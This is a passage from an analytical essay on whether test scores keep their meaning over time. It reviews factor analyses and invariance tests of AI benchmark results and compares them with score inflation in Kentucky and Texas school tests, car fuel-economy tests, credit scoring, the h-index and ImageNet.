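Kearns reviews the earlier work. Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 34 tasks and found three factors, which they called comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, although their factor model fitted poorly (a CFI of 0.70, against the usual minimum of 0.90). Ilić and Gignac (2024) started with 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates. They could not get an acceptable fit using the abilities that psychologists distinguish in people. The factor model that did fit had a general factor, which accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and a factor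 that mixed reading and writing with specialised knowledge.

Kearns suspected that the large factor mostly reflects model size. In a sample of 4,395 models and 19 BBH tasks, the average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and a standard test for the number of factors suggested five. Kearns then fitted a five-factor model with and without size as an influence on the abilities. Including size clearly improved the Akaike information criterion, which balances fit against complexity, lowering it from 222,038 to 218,743. The large factor disappeared, and the estimated abilities predicted results on tasks left out of the analysis better than a rival method did. Two other measures of fit, CFI and RMSEA, were slightly worse with size included (0.978 against 0.984, and 0.068 against 0.062), so the case for this model rests on its simplicity and its predictions.

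Model size explains only part of the general factor. When Kearns removed the effect of size from each task, the average correlation fell only to 0.48. In Ilić and Gignac's data, size explained 25% of the variation in the general factor. If larger models really are more capable, size is also one cause of the ability that the benchmarks are supposed to measure, so it isn't a rival explanation in the way that gaming is.

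Hardy and colleagues compared six possible factor structures using data from more than 4,000 AI models on six benchmarks. They judged each structure by its RMSEA, where lower is better, and by how well it predicted answers left out of the fitting, on an index where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A single general factor had an RMSEA of 0.06 and a prediction index of 0.90. Six unrelated factors, one for each benchmark, predicted better (0.95) but fitted worse (0.09). The best compromise was a general factor plus an independent factor for each benchmark, with an RMSEA of 0.05 and a prediction index of 0.95. Letting the benchmark factors correlate improved the RMSEA to 0.04 but cut the prediction index to 0.77, which suggests overfitting.

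Under every structure, the results for some pairs of items were more alike than the factors could explain. Hardy and colleagues also found that who contributed a model explained about 9% of the variance in scores, more than its architecture did. The contributor category also covers missing documentation and unrecorded differences in training, so this effect can't be attributed to gaming alone.

*Messier* (2026) finds a similar mixture in results collected from newer benchmarks for AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The results share a common signal, but there is also substantial variation specific to each benchmark. In September 2026 Ai2, an American research institute, published an analysis of 100 open-weight models, which separated safety from general reasoning. It included HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests. HarmBench questions asking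 for copyrighted song lyrics were much less closely related to safety than its other questions, so a single HarmBench score combines different things.

One would expect a general factor if models differ in general capability, but also if only some developers trained their models to handle multiple-choice questions well, because that training would raise results on every benchmark in this format. Similarly, a factor specific to one benchmark could reflect a genuine skill or effort aimed at that benchmark. A factor analysis of results from a single date cannot rule out any of these explanations.

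### Comparisons across model generations

To find drift, an analyst has to compare models from different dates on the same items. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) made part of this comparison in *CurveShift*. They started from the widespread impression that AI progress has moved from easy tasks to hard ones, and used data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. The table shows how fast success rates rose on tasks of different lengths, in percentage points per year, before and after September 2024. Meng and colleagues date the start of the "reasoning era" to that month, when OpenAI released o1-preview.

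| Time the task takes a human expert | Before | After | After, predicted from rising ability alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 10 | about 0 | 2 |
| 1–4 minutes | 18 | 17 | 31 |
| 4–15 minutes | 12 | 22 | 29 |
| 15–60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 39 |
| 1–4 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 26 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 13 |

The last column comes from a Rasch model, an item response model in which the chance of success depends only on ability and difficulty. Its predictions are poor for tasks of 1–4 minutes, but it correctly predicts where progress is fastest, because its curve relating ability to success is S-shaped. If an AI model's ability is four logits below a task's difficulty, gaining one logit raises its success rate from 2% to 5%. The next three logits raise it to 12%, 27% and 50%. Progress on hard tasks therefore speeds up even when ability rises steadily and its relation to success on those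 tasks doesn't change.

Performance on the tasks of over four hours improved faster than predicted. But newer agents usually run in newer software set-ups, which can affect scores as much as the model does, so Meng and colleagues could not tell whether the models or the software had improved. They then used LiveCodeBench, where models write solutions to programming-contest problems without such software. It has 1,055 problems that people had labelled easy, medium or hard, and results for 66 models with known dates, 14 of them from before the cut-off.

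The researchers estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems only and held that estimate fixed. Then they fitted the hard problems with

logit P = αθ + cᵢ + δ × post

where θ is the fixed ability, cᵢ is how easy problem i is, and "post" is 1 for models released after the cut-off and 0 for the rest. If hard problems had kept the same relation to ability, δ would be zero. The estimate was +0.40 logits, enough to raise a success rate of 18% to about 25%. At the same level on easy and medium problems, newer models do better on hard ones. In the language of invariance testing, the intercepts of the hard problems have shifted.

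This estimate depends on α, which is how sharply success on hard problems rises with ability compared with the other problems. Meng and colleagues set α to 1 because they couldn't estimate it together with δ. A change in one can offset a change in the other, and the estimates varied with the starting values. If α were 0.83, the value they think most likely, δ would be 0.74. δ would reach zero only if α were about 1.22.

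The 95% interval for δ excludes zero when the researchers allow for a different choice of problems (0.16 to 0.67) or of models (0.09 to 0.60), but not when they allow for a different choice of model families (−0.25 to 0.73). There are only eleven families, and removing OpenAI's models lowers the estimate, before a small correction for bias, from 0.45 to 0.15. Comparing older and newer models within the same family gave a positive result, but the evidence was weak outside OpenAI. It is reasonable to conclude that the relation between easy and hard problems changed for some leading models, but less safe to conclude that it changed for AI models in general.

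The study also doesn't show what changed. Reasoning training may have made the models better at what hard problems require, in which case the shift is real progress that a single score understates. The size of the shift also depends on which problems serve as anchors for estimating ability. It was 0.72 with easy problems alone and 0.32 with medium problems alone.

Meng and colleagues call this a test of invariance across eras, but it covers only one kind of change in one field. They assumed a value for the loadings instead of testing whether the loadings were equal. Zheng and Yang also cite a Stanford course project by Xu (2026) on whether item parameters stay stable across generations. According to their comparison, the project adjusts only partly for ability and has no held-out validation. Nobody appears to have run the full sequence of tests, from configural to strict invariance, on successive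 generations of models. Doing so is getting harder because companies have withdrawn many older models and nobody can run them on new items.

### Linking benchmark versions

Benchmarks are replaced when models answer nearly everything correctly, so tracking progress over several years requires putting different tests on one scale. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) proposes keeping some tasks from one version of a leaderboard to the next and holding their parameters constant. As with anchor items in an exam, the link between versions fails if those tasks have leaked or developers have practised on them.

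The other approach is to run the same models on both versions. This works better with models than with people, because a model with fixed weights does not learn from the first test. The prompts, tools and computing budget must still stay the same.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, used shared models to check the link between two versions of METR's Time Horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that the model completes half the time. Seven systems had results on both version 1.0 and version 1.1, and Costa fitted

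log₂(new) = α + β × log₂(old)

If β is 1, the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor and does not change the growth rate. The estimate was 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), so a doubling on the old version corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. A doubling time of seven months on the old version would become about 5.8 months on the new one (5.0 to 6.9 months across the interval).

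The same seven systems were tested on both versions, so the difference must come from the tasks, the set-up or the way METR estimates the horizon, not from progress by developers. A forecaster who used version 1.0 for early models and version 1.1 for later ones could mistake part of this change for faster progress. Seven systems is a small sample, but the slope stayed between 1.126 and 1.275 when Costa left out each system in turn. Costa calculates that detecting a slope only 10% away from 1 would require about 31 systems.

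The slope linking two benchmarks also depends on the scale used for the scores. Costa linked MMLU to MMLU-Pro through six systems and found a slope of 0.976 with scores in logits, 1.312 with plain percentages and 1.984 with logarithms. A rise from 80% to 90% is ten percentage points, but in logits it equals a rise from 50% to 69%. Logits suit scores that cannot exceed 100%, but six systems are too few to show that logits are the right scale. MMLU-Pro also has different questions, offers more answer options and requires more reasoning, so even a slope of 1 wouldn't prove that the two tests measure the same thing.

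The Epoch Capabilities Index, run by the research group Epoch AI, comes from a 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. As Meng and colleagues describe it, the method uses item response theory to combine different benchmarks into one latent ability, treating each benchmark roughly like an exam item. No model has to be tested on every benchmark, as long as there is enough overlap. If some models were tested on benchmarks A and B and others on B and C, the results on B connect A with C.

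Estimating a single ability from benchmark results assumes that one ability accounts for the results and that each benchmark keeps the same relation to it over time. Suppose an AI model has an ability of 2 and takes benchmark A, with difficulty 0, and benchmark B, with difficulty 2. It should score 88% on A and 50% on B. If its developer has prepared it specifically for B and raised that score to 73%, a statistical model with one ability and equal slopes would estimate its ability at about 2.7 and predict 94% on A and 67% on B. The six-point misfit on each benchmark is the only sign of a problem, and an index that reports only the ability leaves it out. Preparation that helped equally on every benchmark would produce no misfit. Meng and colleagues note that Ho and colleagues did not test whether the items or difficulty levels had changed their relation to ability between eras.

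Links are also less reliable for the most capable models. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) warns that a set of anchor items can place a model accurately only if the model's ability lies within the range of the models used to build the set. If a new model solves every anchor, the analyst learns that it is better than the older models but not by how much. The paper proposes generating harder items when needed and attaching them to the existing scale, but errors in each extension then carry over to the next.

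Costa recommends planned anchor panels of systems or items chosen from across the old score range and from several model families. Such a panel could also help detect drift. If the relation between two benchmarks among older models no longer holds among newer ones, at least one of the benchmarks measures something different for the newer models.

### The same benchmark in different languages

Translation gives some idea of how much item parameters can change when nobody is trying to raise a score. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested about 100 models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems in 11 languages and MMLU questions in seven. They fitted item response models separately in each language and compared the results.

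An item's difficulty in one language had an average correlation of about 0.5 with its difficulty in another. The correlation was 0.72 between German and Russian for the mathematics problems, but only 0.19 between French and Telugu. Discrimination, which corresponds to the loading, hardly carried over between languages, with an average correlation of about 0.10. Estimation error is unlikely to be the main reason, because discrimination estimates from two halves of the models agreed well within each language.

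The way items are chosen can affect whether a shortened benchmark ranks models as the full one does. When Dhar and colleagues chose half of the MMLU items by difficulty alone, the median correlation with the full-set ranking was 1.00 for models not used in the selection. When they chose items by difficulty, discrimination and guessing together, the correlation fell to 0.69. For the mathematics problems, it fell only from 0.97 to 0.95.

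Dhar and colleagues also tested for DIF against English, using the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least as anchors. They concluded that particular items, rather than the language as a whole, cause the instability. The method is suited to finding such items but, like other anchor methods, can't detect a problem that makes every item harder by the same amount.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), a study of safety prompts, shows that the Mantel–Haenszel method, a standard DIF method, can fail when groups' scores are far apart. The method compares test-takers who have the same total score, and it gave no result for about 32% of item-language combinations because too few models had matching scores. Comparing generations of models that barely overlap in ability would raise the same problem.

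### Human questionnaires given to models

Researchers also give models personality tests and other questionnaires written for people. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that researchers can't treat a model's score as equivalent to a human's without first testing for invariance, and gives an example of a personality test that fails this check. The evidence that a test measures extraversion comes from people, and a model can score high without its answers having the same structure or causes.

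In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), 50 models completed 45 human questionnaires, and a single component accounted for 47.1% of the differences between models. This component is not necessarily a human trait. The paper cites Sühr and colleagues (2024), who found that models' answers do not reproduce the latent structure expected in people.

The result varies between questionnaires, and apparent agreement with human answers can mislead. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared the factor structure of models' answers to work surveys with that of human answers. On a work-performance survey, the two structures were similar. On a survey of engagement at work, the average similarity was even higher, at 0.859 out of 1, but random rearrangements of the data reached 0.764, and only 27 of 37 models did better than chance. The models' answers also depended more on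 one general factor than people's did, so they conflated qualities that people distinguish.

A questionnaire written for models avoids the comparison with people, but it still has to measure something outside the questionnaire. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) presents one with 240 items and five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The factors barely changed when the researchers averaged each model's repeated answers before the analysis, so they reflect differences between models rather than random variation between runs. However, the models' self-reports differed from their behavior.

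## Comparing a targeted score with a second measure in schools, cars, credit and science

In the ten-item example, no test of measurement invariance detected gaming that raised every item equally. A second measure that people had little reason to target can still reveal it. If the targeted score rises and the second measure does not, the gain does not generalise.

### What the comparison assumes

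Suppose ability really rises by c, and people also gain g points that help only on the targeted test. Then

gain on the targeted test = c + g

gain on the second measure = rc

where r is the share of the real gain that the second measure picks up. Say students gain 0.40 standard deviations on a state exam and 0.15 on a national one. If r is 1, the real gain is 0.15 and the other 0.25 is specific to the state exam. If r is 0.5, the real gain is 0.30 and only 0.10 is specific. If r is 0.375, the whole gain on the state exam is real.

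The comparison therefore depends on how well the two tests cover the same subject. Suppose a national test covers ten topics in mathematics and the state exam covers six of them. Teachers move lessons from the other four topics to these six, and students gain 0.5 on each of the six and lose 0.3 on each of the four. The state score rises by 0.5 and the national score by about 0.18. The gain of 0.5 fairly describes the students' progress on the six topics but exaggerates their progress in mathematics as a whole.

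If schools coach students for both tests, the difference between the two gains understates g.

Finally, students have to take both tests equally seriously, or any difference in effort has to stay the same over time. If lack of effort lowers national test scores by 0.2 standard deviations in both years, the trend is unaffected. If the loss grows from 0.2 to 0.3, the national test understates the real gain by 0.1. Students may also try harder on the state exam when its stakes rise, which adds to g even if nobody coaches them.

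The unit of comparison also matters, because the same gain in scores can change the pass rate by different amounts depending on the pass mark. If scores follow a normal distribution and everyone gains 0.2 standard deviations, the share above a pass mark set at the old average rises from 50% to 58%, while the share above a mark 1.5 standard deviations higher rises only from 6.7% to 9.7%. Thiessen, Magda and Ho (2008), in *Nonparametric Comparisons of High-Stakes and Low-Stakes Trends*, warn that comparisons of state and national results often confuse the trend in scores with the effect of the chosen pass mark.

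### Kentucky and predictable questions

In the United States, the usual second measure for a state's school test is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). Samples of students across the country take it, and the results have no consequences for them or their schools.

Kentucky overhauled its school system in 1990 and introduced a test called KIRIS. Education Week (1995) described it as a battery of essays, physical tasks and collected classwork, a departure from multiple-choice exams. Scores rose a great deal. In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, Koretz and Barron (1998) used NAEP to examine how much of the rise reflected real learning rather than inflation. Daniel Koretz later wrote in Education Week (2008) that KIRIS produced some of the most serious examples of score inflation in the research literature.

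Kentucky's teachers had a similar impression. In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) report that teachers attributed their schools' first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills. These are only opinions, but teachers had little reason to play down their own schools' results.

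KIRIS was supposed to match what the state wanted schools to teach. In *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* (2005), Koretz argues that this alignment does not prevent score inflation. Any test samples only part of a subject. If teachers neglect the rest, scores will exaggerate what students know, even if every question covers an important topic. Alignment can also make the questions easier to predict.

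Teachers can take advantage of this without seeing the next test. Suppose a test includes an area question every year, with a drawing of a rectangle and the lengths of two sides. A teacher can tell students to multiply the two numbers in the picture. The numbers will be new next year, but the students will still get the answer right. Many would fail if the drawing also gave the length of the diagonal, or if the question described a carpet in words. A second test is likely to include some questions like these, so the gain will shrink or disappear.

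*"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era* looked for signs of this in three states' mathematics and reading tests, after a 2001 federal law raised the pressure on schools. A few of the states' learning standards typically accounted for a large share of the points, while others were consistently left out. Students did better on questions about frequently tested standards. Teachers may have focused on those standards because of the tests, but states may also test some standards often because they are basic ones that schools would teach thoroughly anyway.

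The second measure can also have problems. Kentucky's average NAEP score in fourth-grade reading rose from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998, a statistically significant gain. But Lauress Wise pointed out that the 1998 average left out 8.9% of students, up from 3.9% in 1994. These students had disabilities or limited English. If the extra 5% would have scored 40 points below the rest, including them would have lowered the 1998 average by about 2 points and removed a third of the gain.

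### The Texas miracle

The gains in Texas were so large that people called them the "Texas miracle". Students had to pass the state's test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS), to graduate from high school, and the results affected how the state judged teachers and principals. Texas published the questions after each test and wrote new ones for the next, but the format and content changed little from year to year.

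*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared gains on TAAS with gains on NAEP. In fourth-grade reading, NAEP scores rose between 1994 and 1998 by 0.13 standard deviations for white students and 0.15 for students of colour, while TAAS scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49, depending on the group. In fourth-grade mathematics, Texas's NAEP scores rose substantially (by 0.25 to 0.43) and faster than the country's, but TAAS scores rose by much more. The mathematics comparison is less exact because the NAEP gains run from 1992 to 1996 and the TAAS gains from 1994 to 1998.

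The gap between white and black students also moved in opposite directions on the two tests. In fourth-grade reading, it widened slightly on NAEP over four years, reaching one standard deviation in 1998, but narrowed on TAAS to about half that size. Klein and colleagues suggest that schools with many poor and minority students may have spent more time on test preparation. Some students also scored close to the maximum on TAAS, which would narrow the gap artificially. But a maximum score limits gains, so it can't explain why the gains on TAAS were so large.

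Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* recalls that, two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, this paper seemed to contradict an earlier report from the same organisation that had celebrated Texas's progress on NAEP. The two can be reconciled. The earlier report compared Texas with other states and found that it did well on NAEP after allowing for students' backgrounds. Texas schools could be better than most even if the state test exaggerated their progress.

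A more serious reply is that TAAS and NAEP cover different content. Klein and colleagues did not compare the tests' content, and instead asked how different reading and mathematics could be in Texas from the rest of the country. A critic in the Nonpartisan Education Review made the same objection to a later study that used the Stanford test as a second measure in Texas. The best available comparison of content found that common standards made up only 61% of the item pool, and it covered an earlier state test and a different grade.

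Differences in content could explain the whole gap between white fourth-graders' reading gains on TAAS and NAEP only if r were about 0.42, meaning that less than half of a real gain on TAAS carried over to NAEP. That seems low for two general reading tests, but it is possible if teachers had narrowed their lessons to the kinds of passages and questions on TAAS. Most parents would then say that the TAAS gains exaggerated their children's progress, whether or not they called it inflation.

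Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the students took TAAS in 1997. These were a multiple-choice science test and an open-ended mathematics test, both from the Stanford series, and a hands-on science test. The table shows some of the correlations, first between individual students' scores and then between school averages. Participation in the subsidised lunch programme is a rough indicator of poverty.

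| | Students | School averages |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford mathematics and Stanford science | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| TAAS mathematics and Stanford mathematics | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| TAAS mathematics and hands-on science | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| TAAS mathematics and TAAS reading | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Lunch programme and Stanford mathematics | −0.10 | −0.72 |
| Lunch programme and TAAS mathematics | −0.08 | 0.13 |

School averages usually correlate more strongly than individual students' scores because random error cancels out, as it did for the two Stanford tests. But the correlation between the two mathematics tests vanished when scores were averaged by school. This is what would happen if each school prepared all its students for TAAS about equally, but some schools prepared theirs more than others. Preparation would then change the ranking of schools while largely preserving the ranking of students within each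 school. For the correlation to disappear completely, schools with weaker students would have to gain more from preparation than the others.

Twenty schools is a small sample, but chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the two correlations. The 95% interval for the correlation of 0.02 runs from about −0.43 to 0.46, and the interval for 0.78 runs from 0.51 to 0.91. The schools came from one part of Texas, and Klein and colleagues are reluctant to generalise from them. The study also has no earlier results for comparison, so the school averages on TAAS may have been a poor guide to mathematics from the start.

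The Texas evidence makes it likely that TAAS scores came to measure something different, because a change in the test's difficulty alone would not have changed how the schools ranked. It does not prove this, because the comparison over time does not control for test content and the comparison between schools has no baseline.

### State tests across the country

Researchers studied Texas and Kentucky because their gains were unusually large, so neither is a good example of a typical state. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) makes a broader comparison, using 628 pairs of two-year changes between 2009 and 2024, excluding the pandemic. Each pair compares the change on the state test with the change on NAEP for the same state, grade and subject, in years when the state kept the same test.

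On average, state test scores rose about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores every two years. In Texas fourth-grade reading, the difference was between 0.09 and 0.17 standard deviations. Because 0.05 is about as large as the typical error in a single state's two-year NAEP change, researchers can't reliably detect a gap of that size from one comparison in one state. They need data from many states or a longer period.

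The states with the largest gains on their own tests were not always those with the largest gains on NAEP. After allowing for known errors in both, the correlation between the two changes was 0.47 over the whole period and 0.61 from 2015 onward. Some of this disagreement may come from errors in how states put successive years' tests on one scale. If those scaling errors were as large as is plausible, the correlation from 2015 onward would rise to 0.87, but the average difference of 0.05 would not change.

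reardon and colleagues leave open whether the difference reflects content or inflation. The agreement was generally weaker in reading than in mathematics, and they suggest that this may be because some states include writing in their English tests. That favours an explanation based on content. However, differences in content alone would not make the state test rise faster on average. Something must favour the content or format of the state test, and the obvious candidate is that schools teach with that test in mind. The figures don't show how much of this is useful teaching of the state's curriculum and how much is preparation for particular questions.

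### Fuel use in the laboratory and on the road

In Europe, a car's official fuel use and carbon dioxide emissions come from a standard laboratory test. Manufacturers must meet emission targets based on these figures. The European Commission acknowledges that the effect of the targets therefore depends on how well the test represents real driving.

Road figures have an advantage over NAEP as a second measure because they are very close to what regulators want to know, whereas NAEP can be criticized for covering the wrong content. But road figures also depend on driving style, weather and traffic, which manufacturers don't control.

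The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has compared cars' official fuel consumption with their consumption on the road for years. Under the old laboratory test, cars eventually used 42% more fuel on the road than their official figures, according to Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*, and the gap had more than quadrupled since 2001. Because the gap grew, some of the official improvement did not occur on the road. A constant gap would have done little harm, since buyers and regulators could have added the same percentage to every car's official figure.

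ICCT's *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (2024) shows how far official CO2 figures fell below road figures for petrol, diesel and ordinary hybrid cars. The road figures come from drivers who log their fuel use on Spritmonitor, a German website.

| Carbon dioxide, grams per km | 2009 | 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, on the old test's scale | 146 | 118 | −19.5% |
| On the road | 172 | 162 | −5.8% |

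The official figure fell by 28 grams and the road figure by 10. Manufacturers could have produced this difference without cheating. For example, a system that switches the engine off when the car stops will save more fuel in a test with long stops than on a motorway. Engineers who choose improvements by their effect on the official figure will tend to choose those that suit the test.

Starting in 2017, Europe replaced the old test with the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which is closer to normal driving. According to CleanTechnica (2017), the ICCT expected this to cut the gap by about half but warned that new loopholes could let it grow again.

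The new test gives results about 1.21 times as high as the old one, and the official figure of 118 grams in the table is a conversion from the new test to the old scale. The same cars emit 162 grams on the road, which is 37% above the official figure on the old scale but only about 13% above the new-scale figure of about 143 grams. Comparing an old-scale gap directly with a new-scale gap would therefore show a large improvement even if no car had changed.

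The carmakers' trade association disputed the ICCT's figures, telling Euractiv that the road data were not fully representative (*Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*). People who log every tank of fuel may well drive differently from others. That would affect the size of the gap more than its growth, unless the website's users had changed over time.

Since 2021, new cars have had to carry a device that records the fuel or electricity they use and the distance they travel, according to the European Environment Agency. This gives regulators a second measure that doesn't depend on volunteers. In the first results, real-world figures were more than 20% above the official ones, according to CarAdvice's *Real-world emissions 20 per cent higher than test results claim*. The latest ICCT study, from 2026, uses data from these devices for 2021 to 2023 and found that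 the gap increased modestly for combustion cars and ordinary hybrids.

The increase was far larger for plug-in hybrids, which can run on a charged battery or on fuel. EVMagz reports that their emissions on the road were 265% above the official figures in 2021 and 400% above, or about five times the official figures, in 2023. The ICCT attributes this largely to the official calculation, which overestimates how often people drive on electricity.

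The official figure is sensitive to that assumption. Suppose a plug-in hybrid emits 150 grams per km on its engine and nothing on its battery. If the calculation assumes that 80% of driving is electric, the official figure is 30 grams. If only 30% of driving is actually electric, the car emits 105 grams, 3.5 times the official figure. If a later model qualifies for an assumed share of 85% and drivers behave as before, its official figure falls to 22.5 grams while its actual emissions stay at 105 grams, so the ratio rises to 4.7.

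Regulators began correcting the assumption in 2025 and plan another correction for 2027, but a preliminary draft in the European Parliament proposes suspending future corrections, according to electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026).

Of these cases, the cars are the clearest evidence that a score's meaning changed, because the gap between the two measures grew for years under a single test and the second measure is so close to the real goal. A lower official figure came to depend partly on how well a car suited the laboratory or, for plug-in hybrids, on an assumption about its owner. The data don't show exactly how much of the gap came from these causes and how much from changes in driving. The shift in scale from 2017 is a separate issue that a conversion factor can correct.

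### Credit scores after lenders could sell loans

With credit scores, the second measure is whether the borrower later defaults. Lenders did most of the adapting, rather than the borrowers being scored.

A bank that keeps a mortgage until it is paid off has good reason to find out everything relevant about the borrower. This includes information that is hard to pass on, such as a loan officer's impression that the applicant may soon lose a job. Under securitisation, the lender sells the mortgage to investors as part of a large pool. The investors see only the reported characteristics, such as the credit score, so the lender has less reason to care about the rest.

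In *The failure of models that predict failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) examined this using data on securitised subprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers) issued between 1997 and 2006. They argue that as securitisation increased, lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the reported characteristics, even if unreported information suggested a worse borrower. Models that relied on the earlier relationship between the reported characteristics and default therefore failed.

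The relation between credit score and default can change even when the applicants and their scores stay the same. In a hypothetical group of applicants who all score 620, half have secure jobs and a 5% chance of default, and half have insecure jobs and a 25% chance. A lender who keeps the loans checks applicants carefully and makes 90% of the loans to people with secure jobs, so the default rate is 7%. A lender who plans to sell the loans doesn't check and lends to both halves equally, so the default rate is 15%. A score of 620 on an approved loan therefore indicates more than twice the risk when the lender plans to sell.

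At a score of 720, job security may matter less. If the two chances of default are 2% and 4%, the same change in lending raises the default rate only from 2.2% to 3%. The score still ranks higher-scoring and lower-scoring borrowers correctly, and the gap between their default rates is now wider. The error is in the default probability that investors attach to each score, and it is largest for the lower-scoring borrowers.

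An and colleagues (2012) measured an error of this kind. They fitted a model to fixed-rate subprime mortgages from 2003 and used it to predict defaults on mortgages from 2006. The model's predictions were roughly 40% too low, so if 10% of borrowers had defaulted, it would have predicted about 6%.

Falling house prices are the main rival explanation. A borrower who loses a job can usually sell the house and repay the loan if prices have risen, but not if prices have fallen far enough. If a fall in prices doubled every borrower's risk, the default rate at a score of 620 would rise from 7% to 14%, almost as much as it did when the lender stopped checking. On this view, the default models were reasonable, but analysts failed to foresee the fall in house prices. Default models have also failed in a period with hardly any private securitisation, so securitisation can't be the only cause.

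The pattern of extra defaults can help distinguish the two explanations. If lenders had stopped checking, defaults should have risen most among borrowers for whom unreported information matters most, and more where lenders sold more of their loans. If house prices were responsible, defaults should have risen most where prices fell furthest. Both probably contributed to the crisis.

The credit evidence shows that each score came to indicate a higher risk, which is close to a shift in the scale. It doesn't show that the scores began to measure something else about borrowers. This change in the relation between score and outcome is closer to the problem Lucas described than to construct drift.

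### The h-index and scientific awards

A scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. Jorge Hirsch proposed the index in 2005, and universities and funders now use it to help decide who gets jobs and grants.

Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, compared researchers' ranking by h-index with their ranking by number of awards, including Nobel Prizes and membership of national academies. They took the 1,000 most-cited researchers in each of biology, computer science, economics and physics, and traced their publications and citations year by year. About three quarters of the researchers had no award.

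In physics, the agreement between the two rankings (Kendall's τ) stayed between 0.33 and 0.36 from 1990 to 2010 and then fell to 0.00 by 2019. Across all four fields and two citation databases, it fell from 0.27 in 1989 to 0.16 in 2019. The index also became worse at predicting awards five years ahead, with an average τ of 0.32 for predictions made in 2004 and 0.24 for those made in 2014.

Over the same period, papers gained many more authors. The highly cited physicists averaged 121 co-authors per paper in 2004 and 952 in 2019. Large experiments often list every member of the collaboration on every paper, and each member gets full credit for the citations.

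Koltun and Hafner therefore tested a version called h-frac, which divides each paper's citations by its number of authors before calculating the h-index. If a scientist has five papers with 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 citations, the h-index is 5. If each paper has ten authors, the divided citations are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and h-frac is 3. A member of a collaboration who has 100 papers, each with 2,000 authors and 1,000 citations, has an h-index of 100 and an h-frac of 0.

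The average correlation of h-frac with awards was 0.28 in 1989 and 0.32 in 2019. This helps to rule out the possibility that the decline happened because awards had become a noisier guide to reputation, since more noise should have weakened the correlation for h-frac too.

The largest collaborations explain only part of the decline. When Koltun and Hafner excluded researchers who averaged more than 100 co-authors per paper, the h-index still lost much of its correlation with awards. They see the huge collaborations as an extreme case of a broader change in how scientists publish.

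The sample may exaggerate the decline. To be among the 1,000 most-cited physicists, a person needs either very influential work of their own or a place in a huge collaboration. Within this group, a high h-index often reflects membership in a huge collaboration, which rarely leads to an individual award. Among all physicists, including the many with few citations and no awards, the h-index would probably still correlate with awards. Koltun and Hafner found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis with the less-cited half of their sample, but even these researchers were among the 1,000 most cited in their field.

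The mix of researchers also matters because the h-index favours people with long careers and those in fields where papers receive many citations, as Leiden Madtrics' *Halt the h-index* explains. If the most-cited physicists increasingly come from specialities with many papers and citations, the index will reflect a person's speciality more than it used to. Awards are also biased, since they usually go to a few individuals and may overlook people who made essential contributions to a large experiment, which would make h-frac look better than it is.

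The study directly establishes only a weaker correlation. The success of h-frac makes it likely that the h-index now depends more on the number of co-authors, which would be a change in what it measures. But there is no evidence that scientists formed larger teams to raise their h-index. Particle physicists need thousands of people to build and run their experiments, and would probably have needed them even without the h-index.

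## Comparing AI benchmark scores with fresh tests and other set-ups

AI researchers can create a second measure themselves. They write new items using the same method as an old benchmark and run the same models on both sets. As with state exams and NAEP, the quality of the comparison depends on how closely the two tests match.

### Two early comparisons

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs on which developers of image classifiers competed through most of the 2010s. They compared their models on the same test images year after year, so some of the progress could have been specific to those images. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected 10,000 new test images. They took photographs uploaded to the same site, Flickr, during a similar period, and paid online workers to check the labels much as ImageNet's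 makers had.

Every model did worse on the new images, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older model, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the order of the models hardly changed, and a straight line fitted the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that was 10 points ahead on the old images was therefore about 11 points ahead on the new ones. If developers had gained points only on the old images, the later models would have lost the most accuracy on the new ones, and the slope would have been below 1.

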